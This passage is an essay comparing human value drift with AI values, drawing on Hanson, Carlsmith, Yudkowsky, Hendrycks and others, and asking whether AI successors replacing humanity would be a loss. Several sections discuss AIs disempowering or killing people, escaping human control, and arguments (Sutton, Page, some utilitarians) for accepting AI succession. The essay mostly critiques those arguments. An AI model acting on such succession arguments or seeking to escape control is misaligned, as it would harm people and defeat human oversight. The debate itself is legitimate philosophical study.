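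Hanson quoted this remark again in 2026, but his attitude had changed. In 2018 he treated changing values as perhaps regrettable, but as something people could not yet do anything about. By 2026 he had spent three years worrying about cultural drift and called himself a human "doomer". He had earlier compared AIs to people to question why people feared AIs in particular, and now he also used the comparison to make people worry about human culture.

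Hanson (2025) wrote *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that knowing how a mind was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that people would like artificial sweeteners or use contraception. They conclude that nobody can predict what powerful AIs will want, and that most of the things AIs could want would lead them to kill us.

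Hanson objected that this argument would count against our own changed grandchildren as well as AIs. We could divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a much larger "them", both changed by selection or training. We can't predict what "they" will want, so by the same reasoning they will kill us, and we should prevent them from existing.

The objection succeeds against the claim that we can learn nothing from training, but it is weaker against the claim that we can only learn less from it about AIs than about people. Responding to a repost of Hanson's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Falk Lieder argued that the liking for sweeteners was predictable. Evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and a new chemical can trigger the same detector. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Even if Grunewald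 is right, thousands of human societies have left a record of what people can come to want, and no such record exists for AIs more powerful than people.

### Rivals and descendants

Hanson claims that evolved beings are reliably wary of rivals who exist at the same time, even similar ones, and indulgent towards descendants, even different ones. A farmer may quarrel for years with a neighbour who closely resembles him, then leave the farm to a daughter who plans to run it differently. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that future AIs are currently our descendants, not our rivals, so people should treat them more as the farmer treats his daughter.

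Some readers called it a silly metaphor to describe AIs as our descendants, since AIs have no DNA. Hanson replies that he means it literally. In his general theory of Darwinian selection, things spread wherever they can if they tend to cause similar future things that share this tendency. He calls those future things descendants, whether or not they arise through DNA. If a teacher's pupils adopt her habits and later pass them on to their own pupils, both generations of pupils are her cultural descendants. A novel is also its writer's descendant, and so are novels that imitate it.

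The definition of descendants is so wide that if you kick a pebble and it sets others rolling in the same direction, those pebbles count as your descendants, though they share few features with you and friction soon stops them. Hanson therefore adds that some descendants deserve more indulgence than others. The most deserving inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread in a wide range of conditions. He thinks advanced AIs will meet these standards well because they are already inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can.

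One reader objected that very few evolutionary biologists would call AIs descendants, because in their field a descendant is a biological offspring or the offspring of one. Hanson could meet this objection by choosing another word. But the reader also pointed out that using the same word for children and AIs doesn't give us the same reasons to care about them. Instinct and tradition lead many people to want human children, but not to want AI descendants, especially ones that would replace human children. Another reader said that people love particular human beings and humanity in general, but rarely care about descendants simply as descendants.

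Hanson gave a partial answer in his conversation with Zvi Mowshowitz, which Lantz paraphrased. He thinks creatures loyal to their lineage will outcompete creatures loyal to their present form. Favouring your family helps pass on your genes and ideas, but favouring your generation over later ones does not. Hanson calls a generation an "infertile faction" and thinks biological humans, as opposed to artificial minds, are another. Mowshowitz said that AIs would never have our genes. Hanson replied that they could still have our ideas, such as a preference for democracy over autocracy. Mowshowitz answered that nobody knows how to ensure that.

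This may explain which loyalties will spread, but a woman who wants her grandchildren to live well has no reason to take comfort in machines that share her politics.

The distinction between rivals and descendants also depends on timing. An AI that engineers build in 20 years may be their descendant, but it will compete for land and energy with children alive then. Hanson's standard, that good descendants do little harm to other descendants, would exclude an AI that killed those children.

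Indulgence towards descendants also wouldn't keep people safe from AI. It explains why parents are patient with their children, but the fear about AI is that descendants might harm their ancestors. Hanson says he worries less about this hostility because evolution robustly discourages it. In some spider species, though, the young eat their mother. Grown children mostly leave their elderly parents in peace because of affection, custom and law, and it is uncertain whether AIs would have equally strong reasons to spare us.

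### Biology and culture

Lantz also recounts another conversation, in which the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that AIs could have any values at all, while people's values are limited by their particular biology. She also thought that deeper values, such as happiness, have changed much less than others. Hanson replied that anthropology shows people are very flexible, and that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

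Their claims are compatible. If two societies have similar DNA and very different values, something other than DNA must explain the difference. But DNA could still explain what the societies have in common. Culture determines whether a child grows up speaking Spanish or Japanese, but the child needs human DNA to learn either. Similarly, DNA might limit human values to a certain range, while culture determines where a society falls within it.

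Mowshowitz said he would be mostly content with a galaxy run by people who had the values of China in 2000 BC, though he does not share them, and he thought the same of most past civilisations. He attributed this to features of human biology. Hanson wrote in 2018 that the history of values looks like a random walk and that he saw no obvious limit to how far it could go. If biology does set a limit, human values could change for thousands of years and still stay within a range we would find tolerable.

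That limit might not last. Hanson expects genetic engineering to allow further changes, and ems could modify their brains directly. Someone who trusts human descendants only because of their biology should therefore be nervous about ems who rewrite themselves, even though every em started as a copy of a human brain.

Hanson also expects early AIs to be fairly human-like, because they will take over people's jobs among customers and colleagues who want familiar behaviour, and their makers will constantly test and adjust them. He points out that children acquire values in a similar way, by acting as adults expect until the values become their own. In a comment on Hanson's 2025 essay, a reader quoted Maarten Boudry's comparison of AIs to dogs. Most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which ones reproduce, and people still decide which AIs to develop and release. Hanson accepted in 2018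 that the main danger from AI values would come after people stopped supervising AIs so closely.

Carlsmith has explored how far the usual arguments about AI also apply to people. One essay, on the fragility of value, considers Yudkowsky's claim that a powerful agent with slightly wrong goals could create a worthless future. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangled mess, with final goals that depend on how they resolve their own contradictions. Carlsmith observes that human minds are tangled too. People who want to maximise happiness and people who want only to minimise suffering may live and argue in nearly the same way. With unlimited power, however, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it to contain no one.

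If such small differences ruin everything, most people are as dangerous to one another's ideal futures as AIs are, which Carlsmith does not believe. He thinks many humans would create a much better future than a machine that only wanted paperclips, which suggests that value may be less fragile than Yudkowsky supposed. The question is then how different from us a particular AI or human society would be, which we cannot tell just from the fact that both can change.

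### Whether speed makes the difference

Many people who accept that human values change say AI is different because it will change them faster. Hanson replies that human culture changes quickly too. In 2025 he was not sure why clock time should matter more than the number of events that the creatures involved experience. In 2018 he had suggested that if we care less about the distant future, we should measure its distance by how much changes, not by how many years pass. In a note added to his 2026 argument, he says that ems would start with human values but could also change very fast, so people who fear speed should want to prevent ems as much as AIs.

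The point about ems counts against anyone who would welcome ems but ban other artificial minds because of speed, though not against someone willing to restrict both.

Clock time also matters to people who are already alive. Suppose values change by about the same amount each time the economy doubles. If it doubles every 20 years, someone who lives 80 years sees four doublings. If it doubled every month, she would see 960, as much change as would otherwise take 19,200 years. A fast-running em might experience this as a long, gradual history, but she would experience it as a sudden upheaval. The people who run elections and courts would also have little time to respond, since they think at ordinary speed.

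According to Lantz, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a similar point with Hanson. Aaronson thought people might accept a change of 1 percent in each generation, even if it eventually added up to a very different world. He worried more about an abrupt takeover, partly because people would have less opportunity to influence whatever replaced them. Hanson answered that the objection might then be to fast change in general and have little to do with AI.

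He also disputes that the change is near. He said in 2026 that AIs were not close to doing most human jobs, and that general-purpose technologies usually take decades to have large economic effects. He expected many decades to pass before AIs dominated the world and sped it up.

One reader, who said Hanson had listed him among the people worried about AI, told Hanson that he was equally gloomy about human culture, for similar reasons. But the reader expected AI to disempower people soon enough that ordinary cultural drift would hardly matter by comparison, except where AI accelerated it. This seems to be the best reply to the charge of inconsistency, because someone who thinks two threats work in the same way can still reasonably deal with the more urgent one first.

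### Why the median does not settle safety

The same reader rejected Hanson's focus on the middle of the range of AI values because an AI that wants to wipe out humanity has to succeed only once, while AIs that want to protect people have to succeed every time. He compared this to wildlife conservation, which he found depressing for the same reason.

Even if nearly all AIs remained friendly, a small yearly risk from the hostile ones would add up, as the risks to a long-lived government do. Friendly AIs could lower the yearly risk by watching the others, but how much they could lower it would depend on whether the available weapons favoured attackers or defenders.

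The reader noted that future humans could also be the attackers, so his point does not show that AIs are worse than people. The typical values of either group are poor evidence of safety, because safety also depends on how much values vary within the group and on what its most hostile members can do.

A reader of Carlsmith defended Hanson on related grounds, arguing that intelligent people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but never do because they don't see themselves as a group with shared interests. The reader suggested that AIs might also divide along other lines, with people and AIs on both sides of most conflicts. Another reader replied that unless many AIs had reliably good values, the outcome for humans might be much the same whether or not AIs united.

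Safety may also depend on only some of an AI's motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that safety will depend more on AIs refusing to take dangerous actions when they have the chance than on their wanting the same long-term future as we do. An AI could then develop very strange tastes and remain safe, as long as it still refused to harm people. But if values depend on many parts of a mind, as Hanson thinks, that refusal could weaken as the AI learned.

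### Whether parity calls for more control

Hanson often accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, which means treating it as a hostile outsider merely because it is different. The list of his posts includes one called "Don't Other AIs", dated 25 September 2026. Carlsmith had already examined this accusation in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024).

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's reasoning as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to want a world with nothing of value in it. Hanson thinks both beliefs are wrong, so he concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

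The argument depends on whether AIs are no more dangerous than future humans. Hanson expects AIs to have human-like values because companies will train them to fit into the human economy. Carlsmith thinks this inference is too quick. An employee can do a job well without sharing the employer's goals. Carlsmith also doubts that the law would still protect people once AIs held most of the power.

Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's claim that future humans will be very different from us. Suppose that even without AI, human values would change so much that our descendants would create a world we would consider worthless however carefully we thought about it. That would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to seek more control over human values, but Hanson's comparison would give them no reason to seek less control over AIs.

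Choosing a new being's values need not mean brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. You have not altered Sally's mind, because she never existed. He admits that the example fits present AI less well, because companies don't create finished minds from nothing, and the way they train AIs raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

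Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad that nobody replaced it with one that had different values. Even beings who loved suffering would be glad of this, so our gladness proves little. A better question is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they did not force their values on us. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have had reason to welcome its abolition.

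Hanson cannot easily give that answer, because he denies that reasoning is the main cause of value change. He seems to be saying that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, but that we should follow their example and leave our descendants' values alone. Carlsmith suspects the Greeks would be less horrified than Hanson thinks. He also shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling future people, and thinks people who work on AI should take that discomfort seriously.

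Hanson has since accepted part of this conclusion. He now regards human value drift as a serious danger and looks for ways to steer it, but he still opposes regulating AI because he thinks existing governments would do it badly. The parity argument alone does not support that opposition. If governments became much more capable, the same argument would give people who fear drift a reason to control it in both AIs and humans.

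## Whether it is a loss when descendants' values differ from ours

Hanson's comparison between AIs and human descendants doesn't settle whether anyone should regret a change of values in either. Most people who would regret it seem to rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Certain features, such as consciousness, friendship, curiosity and play, give a future its worth.
2. Descendants whose values have changed will lack those features or will not pursue them.
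3. Our present standard is the right one for judging how good their world is.

If these premises are true, changed values make the future worse than it could have been, though it might still be better than the present. A galaxy full of mildly pleasant lives could contain much more good than the Earth does now, yet be a loss compared with a galaxy full of wonderful ones. Bostrom is describing a loss of this kind when he complains that workaholic agents use up resources.

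Nearly everyone accepts some version of the premise about worth, since few people think a lifeless universe would be as good as an inhabited one. They disagree about what gives a future worth. If only pleasure matters, many strange descendants could meet the standard. Descendants could more easily fall short of a longer list of values, but that list may include the freedom to decide how to live. Anyone who wants their descendants to have that freedom has a reason to accept some of the changes those descendants make.

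### Whether small differences ruin everything

In a 2009 blog post, "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky defended a strong version of the claim that changed descendants would lack what matters. He wrote that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals. Descendants could therefore reject many of our opinions and still satisfy him, as long as they did so in ways that grew out of human thinking.

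In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's examples of beings who have all but one of our values. Beings who never got bored might repeat a single perfect experience forever. Beings who did not care about contact with reality might spend their lives in machines that fed them pleasant illusions. Beings who did not care about consciousness might build a society that seemed to flourish while nobody in it felt anything.

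Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a general argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, a variant of the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Two goals may lead to much the same actions in ordinary life but to very different ones when someone can pursue either without limit.

Suppose a planner has 100 units of effort to divide between pleasure and variety, and the worth of a life is the product of the two amounts. An even split gives the maximum, 50 × 50, or 2,500. A planner who slightly overrates pleasure might choose 60 and 40, which gives 2,400, or 96 percent of the maximum. A planner who cares only about pleasure chooses 100 and 0, which gives a life worth nothing.

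The loss is much smaller if each good thing has some worth by itself. Suppose instead that the worth of a life is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, so that each adds something, but less and less as it grows. The even split now gives about 14.1, and the planner who cares only about pleasure still gets 10, about 71 percent of the best result. Whether value is fragile therefore depends partly on whether each good thing has worth without the others. Yudkowsky thinks that pleasure without variety is worth almost nothing, but a hedonist would disagree.

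Some of Carlsmith's friends disagree, and would be content with endless repetition of the best experience or with bliss in a machine. If they still thought so after reflection, by Yudkowsky's reasoning they would belong in the same class as an AI that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith also quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then diverge to distant towns. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but with unlimited power the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers might fill it with people singing hymns in enormous jewelled cubes.

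If every small difference in values were disastrous, a person could not trust even her later self. A book or a love affair might alter her values slightly, so she would have to take over the universe at once to protect her current values. Carlsmith says the argument leads to this conclusion unless some further fact prevents it, such as a tendency for human values to converge on reflection. He also says that Yudkowsky does not hold this view.

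Carlsmith suggests that much of the fear comes from imagining a single mind with complete power. People with different values already live together fairly well, partly because none of them can remake the world. That limit offers less protection against selection, which can push an entire population in one direction even when nobody has complete power. Carlsmith also admits that a balance of power is not enough, since a crowd of AIs that wanted staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies might be little better than one AI that wanted paperclips.

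### By whose standard

People who discuss the far future judge it by at least four standards and often switch between them. They may ask whether it contains what people alive today want, or what we would endorse after informed and unpressured thought, which could be quite different. Others consider only the welfare of those who exist then, meaning how good their lives are for them. Some philosophers believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, and on that view a future could be good even if neither we nor its inhabitants approved of it.

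The standards give different answers about five imaginary futures. In the first, happy beings devote themselves to an aim that means nothing to us, such as growing ever larger crystals. In the second, contented ems do little except work. In the third, a rich economy runs with no one conscious in it, as in Bostrom's scenario of mindless outsourcing. In the fourth, descendants abandon many of our beliefs because they have heard good arguments against them. In the fifth, a population comes to hold different values only because some lineages grew faster than others.

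| Future | Our present preferences | What we would endorse on reflection | Welfare of those who then exist | Moral truth independent of anyone's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy beings with alien aims | Mostly a loss, because they pursue almost nothing we want, although many people want others to be happy | Uncertain, because we might or might not come to value happiness whatever its source | No loss, because their lives go well for them | A loss only if happiness needs a worthwhile object to be good |
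| Contented ems that mostly work | Partly a loss, because friendship and play are rare | Probably a partial loss, unless we decided that work they enjoy can replace most of what is missing | No loss if welfare is contentment, but a loss if it also requires friendship or leisure | A loss if friendship and play are good in themselves |
| A rich economy with no one conscious | A loss, because nobody is there to enjoy the wealth | Almost certainly a loss, because few values survive the absence of all experience | A loss compared with good lives, though nobody exists to suffer it | A loss unless unfelt complexity or knowledge is good in itself |
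| Descendants persuaded by good arguments | A loss wherever they reject something we want, unless we also want them to correct us | No loss if the same arguments would persuade us | Depends on how they live, not on how they came to their views | Probably a gain, because good arguments tend to lead towards the truth |
| A population changed only by faster growth of some lineages | A loss if the things we want become rarer in total | Depends on the new values, because nobody had to examine them for them to spread | No loss if the lives are equally good | Uncertain, because fast growth is not evidence of being right |

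The economy without consciousness is the clearest loss, though people describe the loss differently. Someone who adds up the good in all lives will count as a loss every happy life that could have existed but did not. Someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody will find no victim once all conscious beings are gone, but could still object to how the last of them disappeared.

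Descendants who change their minds for good reasons pose a problem for anyone who judges by present preferences alone. Suppose a man enjoys hunting, and his great-granddaughter gives it up after hearing an argument that would have convinced him too. Her life is poorer by his present tastes. But he probably also wants correct opinions about how to treat animals, so he already wants to be open to correction. If he gives that wish enough weight, his present standard comes close to reflective endorsement. Yudkowsky allows for this by including metamorals in what descendants should inherit.

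People may reach different conclusions even after a great deal of reflection. Carlsmith describes the hope that they will agree as a strong, convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. In a passage he quotes, Yudkowsky explains that a person with a false belief about the world will make predictions that fail, whereas nothing in the world corrects a person whose goals are consistent but strange. The order in which someone hears two arguments might also affect which one she accepts. The question of what "we" would endorse may therefore have many answers.

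The contented ems are a hard case because selection may have produced their contentment, though they would sincerely report being happy. If welfare is a matter of feeling, their reports are good evidence that they live well. But people often think that a woman raised to want very little has missed something, even if she never complains. Anyone who thinks this should think the same of the ems, and should accept that humans, whom selection also shaped, may be missing things they never learned to want.

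Persuasion and selection could produce the same mix of values in a population. Suppose 60% of people care about wild places today, and only 30% do a century from now. In one history, half of those who cared heard an argument and changed their minds. In another, nobody who cared stopped caring, but they had fewer children than everyone else. Anyone who judges only by the outcome must judge the two histories alike. For someone who asks what we would endorse, they provide different evidence. The first gives some reason to think the concern for wild places was mistaken, at least if the argument was good. The second gives no such reason, because the concern became less common only through differences in birth rates.

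A falling share of influence need not be a loss. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that if more people with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad, since every newcomer has their own values. The reader doubted that anyone alive would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, even though each person would have ten times the influence. Larger populations bring trade and inventions. The reader added that the argument would not hold for newcomers who were warlike or who united against everyone else. Bostrom's own test, the total resources available to eudaemonic agents, fits this point better than a measure of their share would.

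The premise that our present standard is the right one therefore needs careful wording. People cannot help using their own standard, because even deciding to defer to someone else's judgement is itself a judgement. But they can still approve of beings who don't resemble them. A person who values other people's happiness for its own sake is using her own standard when she welcomes the happy crystal growers.

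### A young man's promise

The same problem can arise within one life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should regard the man asking for her consent as somebody else.

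In middle age the man does ask his wife to break her promise. Parfit thought she might reasonably believe that his request does not release her, because she made the promise to the young man, only he could release her from it, and in some sense he no longer exists.

Most people's sympathy with the young man depends on why he later changed his mind. If he simply grew used to being rich, his later request looks like the weakness he had tried to guard against. But suppose he had learned that a hasty transfer would leave the peasants without seed or tools and cause a famine. The young man cared about the peasants, so he would probably have changed his mind too if he had known this. If his wife then kept her promise, she would defeat its purpose. She has to decide what the young man would have endorsed with better information, and the older man's opinion is unreliable because he has an interest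 in the answer.

The nobleman's document also does no more than give away some land, and it leaves the older man free to vote, argue and think as he likes. A generation could protect something from its successors in the same limited way, for example by putting a forest in a permanent trust, without trying to control what they care about. Another weakness of the comparison is that the young man binds only himself and property that will be his, while a generation would bind descendants who never agreed to it.

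### What our ancestors would have thought of us

People who object to their descendants' values might consider how their own ancestors would have judged theirs. A devout villager of 1300 would probably have called modern Europe a terrible loss because so many people have abandoned the faith. She believed such people would suffer forever, and that no amount of food or medicine could make up for it.

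Many people conclude that she would have been wrong about us and that we are likely to be just as wrong about our descendants. Her horror was mistaken where it depended on false beliefs. If there is no hell, her main reason for calling us a loss disappears, and better information might have changed her mind. Some of our fears about the future may rest on similar mistakes.

She might also judge us unfavourably. She could point out, for example, that we have fewer lifelong neighbours, fewer shared rituals and less care of old people at home. We may not feel these as losses, because our tastes changed along with our way of life.

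We have a general reason to distrust the feeling that past changes in values were improvements. Suppose a society's values move one step left or right at random each generation, like the random walk Hanson sees in the history of values. They will typically be about 5 steps from where they started after 25 generations, and about 10 steps after 100. Someone who judges every age by how close its values are to her own will typically find her ancestors of 100 generations ago about 10 steps away and those of 25 generations ago about 5, so history will look to her like progress. She will expect decline at the same rate in the future. People in every other generation would also see progress before them and decline after them, although the values have no overall direction.

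The comparison with our ancestors shows that a generation's approval of its own values is poor evidence that those values are good. This gives people who welcome change as much reason to be less confident as people who fear it, so the comparison does not by itself count against either side. If there is no moral truth and no answer that everyone would reach on reflection, the villager and her modern descendants can both be right by their own standards, and each could regret the other's world without being mistaken.

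Ancestors and descendants also share many values. The villager may have buried several children, and she would have been delighted to learn that almost all children now grow up. By her standards, the modern world has both great losses and great gains. Someone judging the far future can likewise look for what its inhabitants and people today would both want. That will be easier with descendants who still grieve for their dead than with beings without attachments.

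### Whether success is evidence of worth

Another reply to the argument for loss is that whatever outcompetes us deserves to replace us. The plague that Bostrom imagined, which kills every mammal, would outcompete us without deserving to replace us, so the claim is not true in general. Someone could still hold that the winners usually deserve to win in a particular kind of competition, such as peaceful competition between societies whose members can leave, but they would need evidence about that kind of competition.

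Bostrom did not attribute the inference to anyone by name. He thought few people would endorse it openly, but suspected that some were attracted to related ideas, such as respect for the natural order or the belief that might makes right.

Hanson mostly avoids inferring that winners are worthier. When he called descendants near subsistence "basically happy", he was judging by their welfare, not by their success at reproducing. He also wants to keep democracy and open inquiry, though he expects selection to work against them. If he thought winners were always worthier, he would have no reason to mind losing them. He comes closest to the inference when he writes as if being maladaptive counts against a value, but even there he is mainly concerned with what will last.

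Some advocates of AI are less careful. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google's cofounder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "sentimental nonsense". It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), who said that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession". If their only reason is that AI would win, Bostrom's example of a plague is a good answer. They may instead believe that AI would be better as well as stronger, but then they need a reason other than that it would win.

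### Regret without a worse future

A change in values can be regrettable even if the new values are as good as the old ones. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Rescuing Conservatism" that people have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who cares about a particular old building would mind if somebody replaced it with an equally beautiful one, because she values the building itself and not only its beauty. Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could justify the replacement. He was a socialist, and he did not extend this attitude to unjust institutions.

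When a language dies because its speakers' children prefer another, jokes, songs and ways of being polite disappear with it, though the children may express everything they need and live better. On Cohen's view, people who love the old language have a good reason to regret this loss, and they need not claim that the new one is inferior. Hanson's love for the festivals and stories of his own culture seems to be an attitude of this kind.

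Cohen's argument supports keeping valuable things, which is easier to justify than keeping everyone's attitudes the same. It also gives each later generation a reason to keep what it has inherited and come to love. Preventing all change today would deprive our descendants of new things that might have deserved the same loyalty. The argument therefore supports slowing change more strongly than it supports lock-in, and it has little force if the alternative is a vastly better world.

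Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason for people to care about what comes after them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal old age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. Scheffler thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist would see little point in starting decades of research on a cancer treatment, and even writing a novel or teaching a craft might seem less worthwhile. He concludes that people depend on the existence of later generations much more than they realise.

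One can vary Scheffler's example so that people have successors after those 30 days, but the successors care about nothing that matters to us. The cancer researcher would be no better off, because her treatment would help nobody. A mathematician might mind less if the successors still did mathematics. A priest who hoped to hand on a tradition would lose nearly everything he had worked for. Scheffler's argument thus gives people a reason to want some continuity, but how much they need depends on their projects, and a person whose main hope is that others will be free and happy needs very little.

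Timing also matters a great deal. Scheffler discusses a scene in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* in which a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because the end is so far away. Changes in values that take 100,000 years would probably trouble most people as little as the end of the universe does, but the same changes in the decade after their deaths might make much of their work pointless.

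### Welcoming AI successors

These questions have become more practical because some people who work on AI would accept it as humanity's replacement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacked them in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). He distinguishes accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence and energy use, from total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of pleasure minus suffering. He quotes the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, who thinks people should follow "the 'will of the universe'". Hendrycks considers this a version of "might makes right".

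Hendrycks regards the utilitarians as more dangerous because they sound compassionate. In their view, a being's species doesn't affect how much its welfare matters. If AIs could feel more pleasure than people while using less energy, and could exist in far larger numbers, giving them all the resources would produce the most welfare. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into pleasure this efficiently a utility monster. The idea was originally an objection to utilitarianism, and he thinks AI could make such a being real.

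Hendrycks also criticises a compromise that Carl Shulman and Bostrom have described, in which such AIs receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans the other 0.01 percent. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, the human share would still be a hundred times everything people have now. But Hendrycks objects to the priorities behind the division. He expects that most people who hold this view would choose the AIs if forced to choose between human survival and an enormous quantity of AI happiness.

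The essay is more convincing about what the theory implies than about what AI companies will do. Hendrycks cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and about 5 percent because they think it would be fitter. He mentions no survey behind these estimates. Much of his evidence about particular employees concerns marriages, a shared house and links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, but he worries that they might accept some risk of it.

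Utilitarians can reply that an AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and these might include nobody's happiness. It is also uncertain whether AIs can feel anything, and if they can, they might suffer. Utilitarians therefore have strong reasons to keep people alive and in charge at least until somebody can answer these questions. They can also reply that an unpopular conclusion doesn't prove impartiality wrong, since slave owners would have found it appalling that their slaves' welfare counted as much as their own. But utilitarians would still have to favor replacement if they became certain that the successors would be happier and that the two groups could not coexist, which is the case Hendrycks finds intolerable.

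Concern about being replaced extends beyond AI. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successors but still want "posthumans" to take over from our species. These posthumans would be transformed versions of themselves, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. Torres thinks this outlook also leads to human extinction. Even if Torres is wrong about extinction, uploaded minds (ems) who kept rewriting themselves could come to want things as alien to us as anything an AI might want.

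Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers an alternative in which resemblance matters directly. He starts from the problem that ideas such as survival and self-interest do not fit minds that can copy, pause or merge themselves. He proposes that people give more weight to the welfare of those they are more closely connected to. Parents may then care far more about their own child than about a stranger, though the stranger's welfare still counts. Under this theory, descendants whose minds and values had changed greatly would matter less to us, so replacing humanity with happy but alien AIs would look like a bad exchange.

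Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian whom Hendrycks criticises by name in the September essay, had already attacked the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. The theory measures connection by how much information two minds share, and Adelstein argues that such similarity has no moral importance. He says the theory implies that you have slightly more reason to help a stranger who shares your favourite colour than an otherwise identical stranger who doesn't. It also implies that if a stranger's child resembled you more than your own child did, you should rescue the stranger's child from a fire rather than your own. Adelstein thinks parents should help their children for the children's sake, not because the children are partly copies of them. He also objects to an illustrative calculation by Hendrycks in which a person matters to herself about 360 billion times as much as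 a foreign stranger does.

Adelstein's objection about copies applies to a society of ems. In Hendrycks's theory, identical minds share a fixed amount of concern, so deleting 999 of 1,000 identical AIs is nearly harmless. Adelstein replies that torturing a million copies of Bob would then be hardly worse than torturing one. Likewise, a million contented copies of Hanson's contract lawyer would count for about as much as one, at least until their experiences made them different. Many people would accept that the deletion is nearly harmless but deny that torturing a million copies is hardly worse than torturing one, which suggests that losing a pattern and a person's suffering are separate matters.

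Adelstein's own position depends on there being moral truths. Hendrycks reports that he favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly. If correct answers exist and AIs would both find them and act on them, their different values would be an improvement. But if moral reflection doesn't lead all reasoners to the same conclusions, as Yudkowsky believes, the AIs might reason perfectly well and still adopt values we would never endorse.

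In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Christiano asked when people could reasonably hand the future to an AI that did not share their goals. He separated this from whether the AI's own interests matter. An AI may be able to suffer, so that people ought not to mistreat it, without being a good successor. Similarly, most parents would make great sacrifices for a small child but would not let her run the country. Given this distinction, the possibility that AIs are conscious is not enough to show that they should inherit the world, though much of the case for welcoming AI successors assumes that it is.

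Christiano did think some unaligned AIs might be good successors, and one reason he considered was reciprocity. If an AI civilisation would have generously made room for us had it come first, people might have a reason to be generous in return, even if they did not share its tastes. They would have no such reason to be generous to a machine that would have turned us into paperclips. Christiano did not claim to know which AIs would meet this condition, and thought philosophers should work on the question before anyone had to make the choice.
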